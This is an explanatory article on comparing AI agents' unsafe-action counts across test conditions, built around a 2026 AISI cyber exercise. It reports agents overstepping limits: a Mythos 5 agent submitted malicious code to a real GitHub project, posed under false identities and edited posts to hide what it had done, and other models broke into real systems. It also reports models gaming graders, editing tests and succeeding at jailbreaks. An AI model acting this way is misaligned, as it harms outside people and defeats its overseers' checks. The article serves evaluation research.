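# Comparing counts of unsafe actions across AI models tested under different conditions

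## What unsafe-action counts are and why test conditions matter

An unsafe-action count is the number of times an AI model did something harmful, forbidden or outside the scope of its task while working on a set of problems in an evaluation. Evaluators began to need these counts when models could act as agents, running commands, visiting websites, sending messages and working for hours without a person approving each step. Evaluators can check a record of the model's actions to see whether it deceived a stranger, rather than relying on how it answers questions about deception in a chat. AI companies, government institutes and independent research groups publish these counts, and readers use them to judge which model is safer.

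A count of unsafe actions depends on the model, but also on how often evaluators ran it, how long each attempt lasted, what the model could reach over the network, which filters were on and how anyone looked for misconduct afterwards. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced AI models, ran an exercise in which it found 17 unsafe actions by one company's model, two by another company's and none by five other models. Readers need the details of the test to judge how far these figures can be used to rank the models.

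### How evaluators test an agent

A model by itself takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent, evaluators put it inside software called a scaffold, which gives the model its instructions, passes its commands to other programs, returns the results and lets it take the next step. The programs the model can use this way are called its tools.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's later study of the July exercise, reproduces the instructions that the scaffold supplied. In them, the agent is a cybersecurity expert in a capture-the-flag competition, where players break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. The agent had a virtual computer with standard security programs, and tools for running commands, running Python scripts and submitting the flag. One of the guidelines was not to give up if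 the first approach failed. This is ordinary advice for a contest, but it also encourages persistence, and a different evaluator might have left it out.

The scaffold also manages the agent's memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on long tasks the scaffold replaces the older part of the record with a summary, which is called compaction. In the most serious attempt of the July exercise, the summary referred to real people with words such as "persona" and "sim", and the agent went on working from that description. The summary was at most a contributing cause of what followed, because in AISI's later simulated replays the same model kept up its attack after the researchers had made the wording neutral.

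A run is one attempt by one model at one task, from start to stop. The transcript records the model's actions, the results of those actions, and any reasoning that the evaluator can see. Evaluators repeat runs because the same model can act quite differently each time it attempts the same task.

Runs also vary widely in length. *AI Security Incident Case*, a summary by the security company NSFOCUS, reports that the July exercise produced over 212,000 messages in 122 runs, or roughly 1,700 a run. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has since searched around 40,000 of its older transcripts, which contain close to four million messages, or about 100 each. If both sources use "message" in the same sense, the average July run was some 17 times as long as the average archived run, giving the agent correspondingly more opportunity to go wrong.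 This opportunity is usually called exposure, and evaluators can measure it in runs, turns, hours or tokens (the fragments of words in which models process text).

A safety classifier is a separate filter that detects dangerous requests or actions and blocks them. Developers release many of their models with classifiers. Test conditions are everything about a test, apart from the model, that can change the count of unsafe actions. They include whether a classifier is on, the scaffold, the tools, the wording of the task and the state of the network.

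### Why testers take the safeguards off

A safety institute may switch off a model's safety filter and connect the model to the open internet because such tests usually measure how much damage it could do for a skilled user. If a classifier stops the agent at the third step of an attack, the tester learns that the classifier works but not whether the model could have completed the remaining steps. In its *Incident Report* on the July exercise, AISI explains that developers let it disable their filters, as a trusted partner, to bring out a model's underlying capabilities. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, calls the absence of such safeguards standard for cybersecurity evaluations.

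The same aim is a reason to give agents internet access. Human attackers download tools as they work, and a test that doesn't let an agent do the same will probably underestimate the agent's abilities.

All this is sensible for measuring capability. But the list of things that went wrong is a by-product of the test, and it can mislead when used to measure alignment, which AISI (2026) defines in a follow-up post as whether a model "reliably acts as intended". With the filter off and the network open, the count includes actions that a classifier might have blocked in ordinary use, so the rate from such a test is a poor guide to how often the public version of a model misbehaves.

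A comparison between models can still be fair if every model faced the same conditions, but turning classifiers off is a bigger change for some models than for others. Claude Mythos 5, the Anthropic model with the 17 actions, is available only by invitation, and iTnews reports that it ships without the classifiers built into Anthropic's generally available model, Fable 5. OpenAI (2026), the developer of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model with two actions, stresses that the lowered safeguards did not reflect ordinary deployment. The July set-up was therefore closer to normal use for Mythos 5 than for GPT-5.6 Sol, at least as far as filters go.

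### The AISI exercise of July 2026

AISI ran the exercise to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, and not to count misconduct. It already used one of the ranges, and the other was new. Seven models worked on the two ranges in 122 runs. According to OpenAI, an agent had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that the agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a code-sharing website. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines. Staff then reviewed all 122 runs using automated scans and expert reading, and found 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, which AISI calls "unsanctioned". These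 actions occurred in 10 runs between 25 and 28 July.

In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 searched GitHub for terms related to the exercise and found an unrelated project, which it treated as a way into the range. It submitted code with hidden malicious content, created false identities to vouch for the code, and sent messages and files to real people. When someone objected publicly, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. On his blog, Willison (2026) describes a timeline from AISI's technical report that covers 34.5 hours of this activity.

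The project's maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only inside an isolated environment. AISI found no real-world harm, though it acknowledges that some actions had a limited effect and that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided. None of the agents broke out of AISI's own systems, because they had internet access from the start.

GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions were milder. In one, according to OpenAI, the model used a GitHub access token that another lab's agent had left in public view, tried to get around account and request limits, and registered accounts with outside services. In the other, it exposed a server in its test environment to the public internet. The server held attack code meant for software inside the range, but the setup did not work.

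The table shows the totals. The first three columns of figures come from AISI, except for the count of nine affected Mythos 5 runs, which appears in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Dividing these figures gives the percentages.

| Model | Runs | Unsafe actions | Runs with at least one | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 17 | 9 | 21% |
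| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 2 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| All seven | 122 | 19 | 10 | 8% |

AISI names several circumstances that contributed. The agents had open internet access, the classifiers were off, and nobody was monitoring the runs live with a purpose-built tool. In a number of runs, an error in the task prompt implied that the task could not be solved within the permitted scope. The prompt listed networks to attack and several systems to leave alone, but the agents had no rules for using the internet and no specific instruction against manipulating people. AISI intended the agents to stay within the simulated range, but they had to infer that strangers on GitHub were outside it. Most people would expect a well-behaved model to infer this, and AISI says it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

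### Reading "17 against 2"

The simplest interpretation is that Mythos 5 is the more dangerous model, and the figures support it. Mythos 5 took about 0.40 unsafe actions per run, compared with 0.06 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a ratio of about seven. The share of runs with unsafe actions differs by about the same factor (9 of 43 runs against 1 of 35). Mythos 5 had slightly more runs, but that does not explain the gap. A significance test would show how easily chance could produce it. Both models worked in the same exercise, with classifiers off and the internet open. Mythos 5 also attempted the attack most often in the simulated scenarios that AISI built afterwards.

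The figure of 17 is weaker evidence than it appears, because the actions were not separate events. AISI writes that the 19 cases "clustered into a few connected behaviours" and came primarily from a single sustained line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent. The false identities, the messages and the edits after the objection all followed from that agent's mistake about its target. The count therefore partly reflects how long one run lasted before AISI stopped it.

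If each action belongs to one run, a single run can account for at most nine of Mythos 5's 17 actions, because nine runs had at least one action each. Removing a run with nine actions would reduce the model's total to eight, but its number of affected runs would fall only from nine to eight. The gap with GPT-5.6 Sol would shrink by half when measured in actions and hardly at all when measured in affected runs. The nine-action limit also means that one run cannot account for most of the 19 actions, so AISI's "single sustained line" either extended over several runs or describes the seriousness of the activity better than its share of the count.

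The effect may well have extended over several runs, because the runs were not isolated from each other. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Some of the nine affected runs may therefore be in the table because of an earlier one. The effect also crossed from one company's model to another's. The token that GPT-5.6 Sol picked up came from another lab's agent, very probably Mythos 5, since AISI found such actions in no other model's runs. If AISI had tested GPT-5.6 Sol alone, that token would not have been there, and the model's count might have been one, although it might also have found another way to misbehave.

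GPT-5.6 Sol's count of two depends on how its actions are grouped. The first action covers a borrowed token, attempts to get around limits, and new accounts with outside services, which could have been counted as three separate actions.

The set-up also affected the counts. Without internet access, no agent could have written to a stranger on GitHub, so the count of such actions would have been zero for every model. AISI accepts that its design choices enabled the behaviour to some degree. But the set-up could explain the differences between the seven models only if their conditions differed, which could have happened in at least three ways.

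The faulty prompts are the most worrying because an agent whose instructions imply that the task has no permitted solution is under more pressure to look for a forbidden one. If most of these prompts went to Mythos 5, they explain part of its excess. They cannot explain all the unsafe actions, because in some runs the agent behaved this way even though it had what it needed to solve the task as intended. The ranges could also explain part of the excess if one was harder and Mythos 5 had a larger share of its runs there. AISI ended all runs at once on 28 July, so those still in progress had less time in which unsafe actions could occur, and they may not have been spread evenly across the models.

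AISI does not give the figures needed to settle these points in its post. It does not report how many runs had a faulty prompt or how many took place on each range, either in total or by model, and it refers readers to the technical report for further detail. It also does not name the five models with no unsafe actions or say how it divided 44 runs among them. An even split would give each model about nine runs. Nine runs without an unsafe action are weak evidence that a model is safe, and the same row of the table could include a model with only three or four runs.

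## Deciding what the comparison is meant to show

AISI's totals describe 122 runs over a few days in July 2026. Anyone who uses them to choose a model, or to decide how tightly to contain one, is making a claim about future runs. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a medical example to show how such claims go beyond the data. Suppose 65% of the patients who took a new treatment in a trial lived for three years, against 40% of those on the old one. Those figures describe only the trial. Saying that the new treatment would help other patients requires an inference, and calling it the better treatment also requires a judgment about side effects, cost and whether three-year survival is the right outcome to compare.

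The target of a comparison is the exact quantity it tries to estimate, which statisticians call the estimand. Evaluators need to choose it before the first run, since it settles which filters stay on, which tasks the agents get and whether every model should have the same settings at all. Agent tests usually aim at the model's own tendency, at its worst case, or at the behaviour of the product that users receive. All three can use the same basic measure:

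P(at least one unsafe action in a run | model, conditions c)

This is the probability of at least one unsafe action, given the model and the test conditions c. The targets differ in what c includes.

### The model's own tendency

Call a run with at least one unsafe action an unsafe run. The tendency of a model m is then

P(unsafe run | m, c₀),

where c₀ is one fixed set of conditions that every model faces. The case for this target is the case for controlled experiments in general. If the tasks, tools, filters and time limits are the same, a difference too large for chance must come from the models. Developers need this to learn whether a change in training made a new version more restrained.

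A filter would interfere with measuring a model's tendencies, because it can hide what the model would have done. Similarly, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company tests disallowed content without system-level safeguards because it wants the model's underlying behaviour to meet its standard. Anthropic relied on the same idea in its launch announcement for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share one underlying model. It reported its alignment assessment of Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5 would be similar. The inference is reasonable for tendencies, but the two products have different filters and can behave differently in use.

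The result still applies only to c₀. The model that behaves best on short office tasks may not behave best in a thirty-hour hacking exercise, and no choice of c₀ is neutral. The count also depends on a model's skill as well as its willingness. The five models without an unsafe action in July may have been more restrained than Mythos 5, or some of them may have lacked the skill to do the same kind of thing. Counting attempts as well as successes only reduces this problem, since a weak model may never find an unsafe action to attempt.

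### The worst case with safeguards removed

For the worst case, the evaluator lists a set C of conditions that could plausibly arise without safeguards, and looks for the highest rate among them:

maximum, over all c in C, of P(unsafe run | m, c)

This comparison is useful to people who make containment decisions, such as how far to isolate a test machine, whether staff may run the model with internet access, and whether to give partners an unfiltered version. The July exercise, in which unfiltered agents wrote to real strangers, is a good reason to make it. AISI concludes that harm may come from capable agents in internal research or privileged-access settings, as well as from people who misuse public products.

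Testing in one set-up gives only a lower bound on how unsafely a model can act, because a worse set-up may exist that nobody has tried. Anthropic learned this from four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment that severe. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope.

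Evaluators therefore have to search for the settings that elicit each model's worst behaviour. A fair search may use different settings for different models, because a prompt or scaffold that elicits the worst behaviour from one model may have little effect on another. Evaluators should put equal effort into searching on each model rather than use the same settings for all of them.

Searching for the worst set-up also inflates the estimated rate. Suppose a model's true rate of unsafe runs is 10% in each of ten set-ups, and an evaluator does ten runs in each. There is about an even chance that at least one set-up will show three or more unsafe runs, and an evaluator who reported that set-up as the worst case would put the rate at 30% or higher. Fresh runs in the set-up that looked worst will correct this.

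### The product as users receive it

A buyer needs a different quantity, an average over the work that users bring:

sum over tasks t of (share of use that is t) × P(unsafe run | m, c_m, t)

Here c_m is the form in which the company supplies model m, with its own filters, default settings and access rules. These conditions differ between products, as they should for this target. The resulting rate comes closest to what happens to customers and to the people their agents deal with. A filter that works lowers the rate, so the company gets credit for it.

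The mix of tasks can matter as much as the filters. According to Anthropic, early data showed that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions ran without any classifier intervening, and in those sessions Fable 5 performs effectively the same as Mythos 5. A test of Mythos 5 on report-writing would be a fair guide to Fable 5 for a firm whose staff only write reports, but not for a firm that does security work.

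OpenAI says it estimates part of this quantity by taking past ChatGPT conversations with an older model, GPT-5.5, having GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and labeling the replies automatically. It forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would violate its harassment policy. To check the method, OpenAI also simulated GPT-5.5 and compared the result with that model's real record. The median error was a factor of 1.2.

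The forecast uses real user requests but counts the model's own output, so it reproduces the product's tasks without its outer filters. It also replaces only one reply per conversation. A long agent run is harder to replay because each new action changes what the agent sees next. Anthropic says that building alignment tests representative of deployment is an open research problem.

How much a model should reason before it answers depends on what the test is meant to show. In its August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran safety tests at the lowest available reasoning settings, to reflect the vast majority of use, and capability tests at maximum effort, to get an upper bound. Both choices make sense, but figures from the two kinds of test should not be compared with each other.

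Filters also complicate the product rate. An agent that a filter stops at the first step takes no unsafe actions but completes no tasks, so evaluators should report completed tasks alongside unsafe runs. With Fable 5, they also need to record which model acted, because an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over when a classifier detects a request in a restricted area.

### Identical settings can be unequal treatment

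Switching off the classifiers for every model, as AISI did in July, changes Mythos 5 less from its normal form than it changes GPT-5.6 Sol. The companies' documents confirm this.

Fable 5, the general-use version of Anthropic's model, has classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on its output to copy its abilities). Mythos 5 goes to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. iTnews describes it as a model without Fable 5's classifiers, while Anthropic makes the narrower claim that it is the same model with "the safeguards lifted in some areas". Anthropic says it has lifted the cyber safeguards for these partners, and those are the ones that matter here.

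OpenAI normally serves GPT-5.6 Sol with additional safeguards. Activation classifiers monitor the model as it writes and can stop an unsafe answer partway. OpenAI also scans certain conversations, blocks unsafe output in real time, and uses automated systems to detect suspicious patterns across conversations. It says Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on its previous models.

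Two facts make the contrast between the models less sharp.

AISI says the models are "not commercially available" in the configurations it tested. For Mythos 5, this may mean only that the general public can't buy it, since Anthropic has published a price and supplies it to partners. It may also mean that AISI's copy lacked checks that the partners' copy keeps. In that case, AISI tested Mythos 5 in an altered form too, though probably a less altered one.

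OpenAI also gives vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The article came out a month before the GPT-5.6 system card, so the terms for Sol may differ. If they are similar, AISI's configuration was close to what those customers use.

How the inequality affects "17 against 2" depends on which products the reader is comparing. Someone comparing the partners' Mythos 5 with the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol should expect a wider gap than AISI found, because restoring Sol's filters would probably lower its rate and leave Mythos 5's unchanged. Comparing Fable 5 with the ordinary Sol would mean restoring filters on both sides, and both rates might then fall close to zero on a hacking task, so the gap could vanish. The July figures therefore can't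 rank Fable 5 and the ordinary Sol, the two products most people can buy.

Companies also differ in how they divide safety work between training and filters. OpenAI trains GPT-5.6 to refuse prohibited cyber help and adds real-time checks, account-level signals and monitoring. When an evaluator switches off the classifiers, the training stays in place, so companies that rely more on filters lose more of their protection. Testing this way is fair for comparing how restrained the models are, but not for judging everything the companies do to keep their products safe.

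### When two rates measure the same thing

Chouldechova and colleagues developed their argument about attack success rates, the share of harmful requests for which a jailbreak succeeds. A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to do what it should refuse. In their view, two rates support a conclusion about safety when it makes sense to compare the quantities behind them (conceptual coherence) and each rate measures its quantity accurately (measurement validity). To check either condition, an evaluator has to write down a rule for what counts as success, the range of goals from which the test requests come, and the conditions of the attack.

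Their main example is a comparison by Huang and colleagues of two jailbreaking methods on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. One method succeeded on 89% of requests and the other on 31%. But the first method produced 392 responses to each request and a scoring model picked the most promising, while the second produced only one. If one response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%, so most of the gap could come from the number of tries.

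Chouldechova and colleagues then tested the effect of repetition alone. They sent harmful requests without a jailbreak to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each at a high randomness setting, and got at least one harmful answer for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 jailbreaking methods had reached 88% on that model. The two studies used different judges of harmfulness, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the jailbreaks look much less impressive next to the result for repetition alone.

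Agent runs have the same problem, though less visibly, because each message is another chance for an unsafe action. If an agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an unsafe action at each message, independent of what came before, 1% of its runs would be unsafe at 100 messages, about the average length in AISI's archive. For the same agent, the figure would be 16% at 1,700 messages, about the average in July. Real unsafe actions cluster, so the effect of run length will be less neat, but a rate per run means little unless the evaluator states how long the runs were.

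Measurement can fail even when the quantities match. If a judge catches a share s of the real cases and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, a true rate α will appear on average as

s × α + f × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and a judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. A fair comparison therefore requires the judge to make each kind of error equally often for every model, not just to be equally accurate overall. Evaluators can confirm this only by checking the judge's errors on each model separately.

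The argument is sound, but readers can apply it too strictly. Chouldechova and colleagues call comparable targets a necessary condition, yet no two agent tests match in every detail. A mismatch is less of a problem when we know which model it favors. If a model with its filter on still has more unsafe runs than another with its filter off, the unequal conditions strengthen the case that the first model is more prone to unsafe actions.

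That reasoning assumes filters never provoke unsafe actions, which is not certain. A filter that blocks the permitted route could put an agent under the same pressure as the faulty prompts did in July. The assumption needs a separate test that runs the same model with the filter on and off.

Some findings need no comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt tests that serve as an existence proof, and AISI's most confident statement about July, that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new", is of this kind. A single well-documented run can show that a model is capable of such behaviour, whatever the other six models did.

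### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared the results with those of four of its own models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models because they would have interfered with the tests.

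OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted to study how models tend to behave. OpenAI wanted to see which concerning behaviours the models might attempt, and did not try to estimate how likely these were in the real world. Anthropic, in a passage that VentureBeat quotes, said it was interested in "model propensities for harmful action", leaving aside how often the opportunity would arise or whether the action would succeed.

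Neither company offered the results as a strict ranking. OpenAI wrote that it was not aiming for "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons", since each company had different access to the other's models and knew its own much better. In one test, for example, OpenAI gave Claude the same conversations that human testers had used to get particular OpenAI models to break their instructions. Those conversations targeted weaknesses in OpenAI's models, and Claude might have had different ones.

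Errors by the automatic grader also affected the comparison. In a jailbreaking test with 60 questions in about 20 variations each, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI reviewed many of the failures by hand and attributed most of the difference to grading errors. The grader tended to go wrong when a model steered a request towards something harmless without bluntly refusing. It made more errors on the two Claude models, which is the unequal judge error that Chouldechova and colleagues warn about.

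Anthropic's half had biases that could work in the opposite direction. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of that half, lists text-based scaffolds that may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage, and heavy reliance on Claude models for scoring. It also reports that Claude models succeeded more often at subtle sabotage, mainly because they were better agents in general, and that o4-mini was relatively effective at sabotage after allowing for general ability. A reader comparing only raw success rates would have mistaken the Claude models' general skill for a special talent for evading oversight.

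Some of the findings hold up despite this because the bias worked against them. Anthropic found o3 better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4 on most dimensions, although the scaffolds may have put o3 at a disadvantage. OpenAI found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 clearly easier to jailbreak than the Claude models, although its grader was harder on Claude. Narrow differences, such as the one between Claude and o3 on the jailbreaking test, are less reliable.

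### Matching the test to the decision

An evaluator can use the decision to choose the target, then use the target to choose the settings. The last column of the table gives the minimum conditions for each purpose.

| Purpose | Target | Conditions the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Find out which model's training left it more prone to unsafe actions | Tendency | Same tasks, scaffold, tools, network access and run length for all; filters off for all; no tasks tuned against one model; a judge with similar errors on each |
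| Decide how tightly to contain a model, or whether to give partners an unfiltered version | Worst case | Filters off; many set-ups, adapted to each model with equal effort; fresh runs in the worst one |
| Choose a product to buy | Product as received | The version the buyer would get, with its filters and default settings; tasks in the proportions of the buyer's own work; completed tasks counted too |
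| Find out what a filter contributes | Difference between two rates for one model | The filter on in half the runs and off in the other half, with everything else the same |
| Check whether an update made a product safer | Product as received, old version against new | The same sample of real requests, judge and rules for both versions |
| Show that a behaviour can happen | No comparison needed | One confirmed case with a full transcript and a record of the conditions |

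## Defining, finding and counting unsafe actions

Whichever target an evaluator chooses, someone has to decide for each run whether the agent did anything unsafe. Two careful people can read the same transcript and disagree, so evaluators need to write down the rule for deciding before the runs start, while they still don't know which model it will favour.

### What counts as unsafe

AISI's July count covers "distinct actions beyond the scope of the testing parameters". According to OpenAI, AISI included the two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol because they involved real accounts and services outside the range and were not needed for the task. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. A download also uses a real outside service, but it is acceptable because the task needs it. The second reason is therefore harder to apply, since reviewers can disagree about what a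 task needs.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a separate study of agents in hacking tests, uses a different rule, under which an agent cheats if it takes an out-of-scope or explicitly disallowed action to reach its goal by a shortcut or another unintended route. Looking up a published answer is cheating under this rule, although it harms nobody. An agent that carelessly crashed a stranger's server might not be cheating, because it wasn't trying to take a shortcut. The two AISI rates measure different things, so neither can be used to confirm the other.

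Neither rule depends on what the agent believed, which is sensible. When Anthropic first described the break-ins by Claude models during its tests, it explained that the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. If a rule excused honest mistakes, the count would depend on what a model claimed to believe in its reasoning.

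The rule also has to cover refusals, half-finished acts and broken runs. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes agent tests that several governments' AI institutes ran together. Each kind of task had a written list of pass and fail outcomes. When the user asked for something malicious, an agent failed if it carried out even part of the request. When the task was harmless but a file contained a hidden malicious instruction, an agent failed if it obeyed the instruction or refused the harmless task. Human reviewers marked a run "NA" if none of the outcomes fitted, for instance because a technical fault hid what the agent would have done.

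That scheme suits a product test, where an agent too cautious to be useful should fail. But its failure rate isn't a rate of unsafe actions, because it counts an overcautious refusal the same as sending a user's money to a thief. An evaluator who wants to compare unsafe actions should report refusals separately.

### Attempts and completed acts

In a late 2025 study by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, counting attempts gives very different results from counting successes. CAISI used a language model to search records of its past agent tests for two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, an agent obtains information it was not meant to have, such as a published answer. In grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task.

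On Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, CAISI found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a challenge by finding the flag or a walkthrough online. It found one such case for o3, an older OpenAI model, and none for the others. It also searched for agents that tried to guess the flag from hints in the task. All 14 models in that search did this on at least one challenge, some of them in most of their attempts, and no guess was ever right. Most of the models would therefore have a count of zero if only successes were counted, but none would if failed guesses were counted too.

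The same gap appeared on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. On five of 498 tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini passed the tests with code that did not properly fix the bug. CAISI also found eight instances of o4-mini editing the tests, which could not affect its score because the scorer restores the original tests before grading.

Attempts are the better measure of a model's own tendency, while completed acts matter more for estimating damage. An evaluator can serve both purposes by recording whether each attempt succeeded, failed on its own, or was stopped by a filter or a person. In July, AISI rightly counted an attempt even though the open-source maintainer had rejected the malicious code.

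It also helps to record why an agent did not complete an unsafe action. Järviniemi and colleagues, who scored their simulated attacks by stages, looked at the reasons models gave in runs where they did not complete an attack. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical barriers, such as being unable to open an email account. A count of completed attacks is the same in both cases, although a model that stopped only because of a barrier may well go further without it.

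CAISI warns readers to treat its charts as a summary of what its current search tool detected "rather than an absolute claim about the behavior of any model". The records it searched came from tests it had run for other purposes, so models differ in which tasks they attempted and how often. If GPT-5 had three times as many runs on Cybench as o3, its three cases and o3's one would represent the same rate. Human reviewers confirmed the successful cases, but the tool could have missed others.

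### Merging linked steps

An agent may take several smaller actions to carry out one plan. In one of the break-ins that Anthropic investigated, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. According to Anthropic, the model uploaded three versions, 15 outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to enter a security company's database. A reviewer could count the whole incident as one unsafe action, count the three uploads and the database entry as four, or include each installation and count more than fifteen.

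Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) counts these as one incident, so it reports three incidents in six runs. The totals rose to four incidents in seven runs when Anthropic found another case.

Cases at different AI companies can also be merged into one incident. Irregular, the security firm that built the tests behind these break-ins, argued that the cases the companies disclosed came from a single test scenario and were "not materially separate incidents". The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes the computer scientist Alan Woodward in reply: "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". Woodward is right if the aim is to count the outsiders the agents reached. Irregular's argument has some merit when the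 aim is to assess the models, because cases that share one flawed set-up are not independent evidence about them. Evaluators can keep both kinds of information by recording the run, scenario, target and cause of every event.

A workable counting rule is to merge all steps in one run that serve the same aim against the same target, and to start a new action when the aim or the target changes. Under this rule, the false identities, the reassuring comments and the later edits in July's worst run would count as one action, because they all served to get one piece of code accepted. Other rules would work just as well, provided the same reviewers apply the same rule to every model.

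### Grading severity

AISI assessed each July event for its potential to cause real-world harm. If it had graded the events by outcome, it would have rated the attack on the open-source project as harmless, even though the attack failed only because a maintainer was paying attention.

Outcomes still matter, though, and grading actions by actual harm can rank them differently from grading them by potential harm. Anthropic found the most serious impact in the Opus 4.7 runs, where the model took credentials and reached several hundred rows of a real company's data. In its later alignment assessment, Anthropic was most concerned by Mythos 5, because of how far that model went and the evidence it disregarded. A single scale would have hidden one of these judgments, so it is better to give each action one grade for what it could have done and another for what it did.

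Severity grades should not be added up or averaged. A total would imply that some number of trivial acts equals one grave act, and nobody has measured that number. Counting the runs that reached each grade avoids this problem. It also shows when two models with the same overall rate of unsafe actions differ in how severe those actions are.

### Actions, runs and scenarios

The July exercise gives three versions of the same comparison, using AISI's totals and Anthropic's figure of nine affected Mythos 5 runs.

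| Measure | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | 17 | 2 | 8.5 |
| Unsafe actions per run | 17 / 43 = 0.40 | 2 / 35 = 0.06 | 6.9 |
| Share of runs with at least one | 9 / 43 = 20.9% | 1 / 35 = 2.9% | 7.3 |

The raw totals make the gap look slightly larger than it is because Mythos 5 had more runs. The other two ratios are nearly equal because both models took about two unsafe actions per affected run (17 / 9 = 1.9, compared with 2). In these data, the choice of unit slightly changes the size of the gap but doesn't change the order of the models.

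Counting unsafe actions can rank models differently from counting affected runs when one model's unsafe actions are concentrated in a few runs and another's are spread out. Suppose two models have 20 runs each. Model A takes ten unsafe actions in a single run, and model B takes one in each of five runs. Model A looks worse by actions per run (0.50 against 0.25), but model B looks much worse by share of affected runs (25% against 5%). The share of affected runs is usually the better main figure because it estimates the probability of an unsafe run, which all the targets in the previous section use, and doesn't depend on how finely a reviewer splits a chain of steps. The number of actions should be reported beside it, as a sign of how much unsafe behavior occurred in the affected runs.

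Counting affected scenarios rather than affected runs limits the influence of a few faulty tasks that produce most of the misconduct. On CVE-Bench, where agents must exploit a known software flaw, CAISI found that several models used loopholes in particular tasks. If an evaluator repeated those tasks more often with one model, that model's share of affected runs would rise. The share of scenarios in which a model acted unsafely at least once is less sensitive to this, but it tends to rise with more repetitions, so each model needs the same number of runs per scenario.

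Differences in run length can also reverse the order of two models. Suppose model C has two unsafe runs out of 20, at 100 turns each, and model D has three out of 20, at 300 turns each. Model D has a higher rate per run (15% against 10%) but a lower rate per 1,000 turns (0.5 affected runs against 1.0). In July, the order would have flipped in this way only if Mythos 5's runs had been, on average, more than seven times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's.

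Dividing by turns makes sense when the evaluator set the difference in length, for example by stopping one model's runs early, but less sense when the difference comes from the models' behaviour. An agent that shows restraint by recognising an impossible task and giving up has a short run, while one that keeps trying for thirty hours can take so many turns that its misconduct looks rare. Dividing by tokens or hours has further drawbacks, because models split text into tokens differently and write reasoning of very different lengths, and hours depend partly on how fast the company's computers run the model. In most comparisons, it is best to give every model the same limits, report affected runs, and state the average run length beside them.

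The denominator should also contain only runs in which the unsafe action was possible. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and six of them contained a break-in, or about 4 in 100,000. Its widest search covered roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds. Anthropic already knew of a seventh run by then, and the search found no others as severe, which makes the rate about 1.5 in 100 million. The rate per transcript fell almost 3,000-fold, even though the number of known cases rose by one, because most of the added transcripts came from work where a break-in was hardly possible.

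### Refusals and runs that end early

When a model refuses the task at the first turn, that run counts as a safe one in the denominator of its rate of unsafe runs. If the model refuses half of its runs and acts unsafely in 20% of the rest, its overall rate is 10%. The 10% rate measures how often the model acts unsafely when given this task, while the 20% rate measures how often it does so once it has started. Evaluators should report the number of refusals so that readers can work out either rate.

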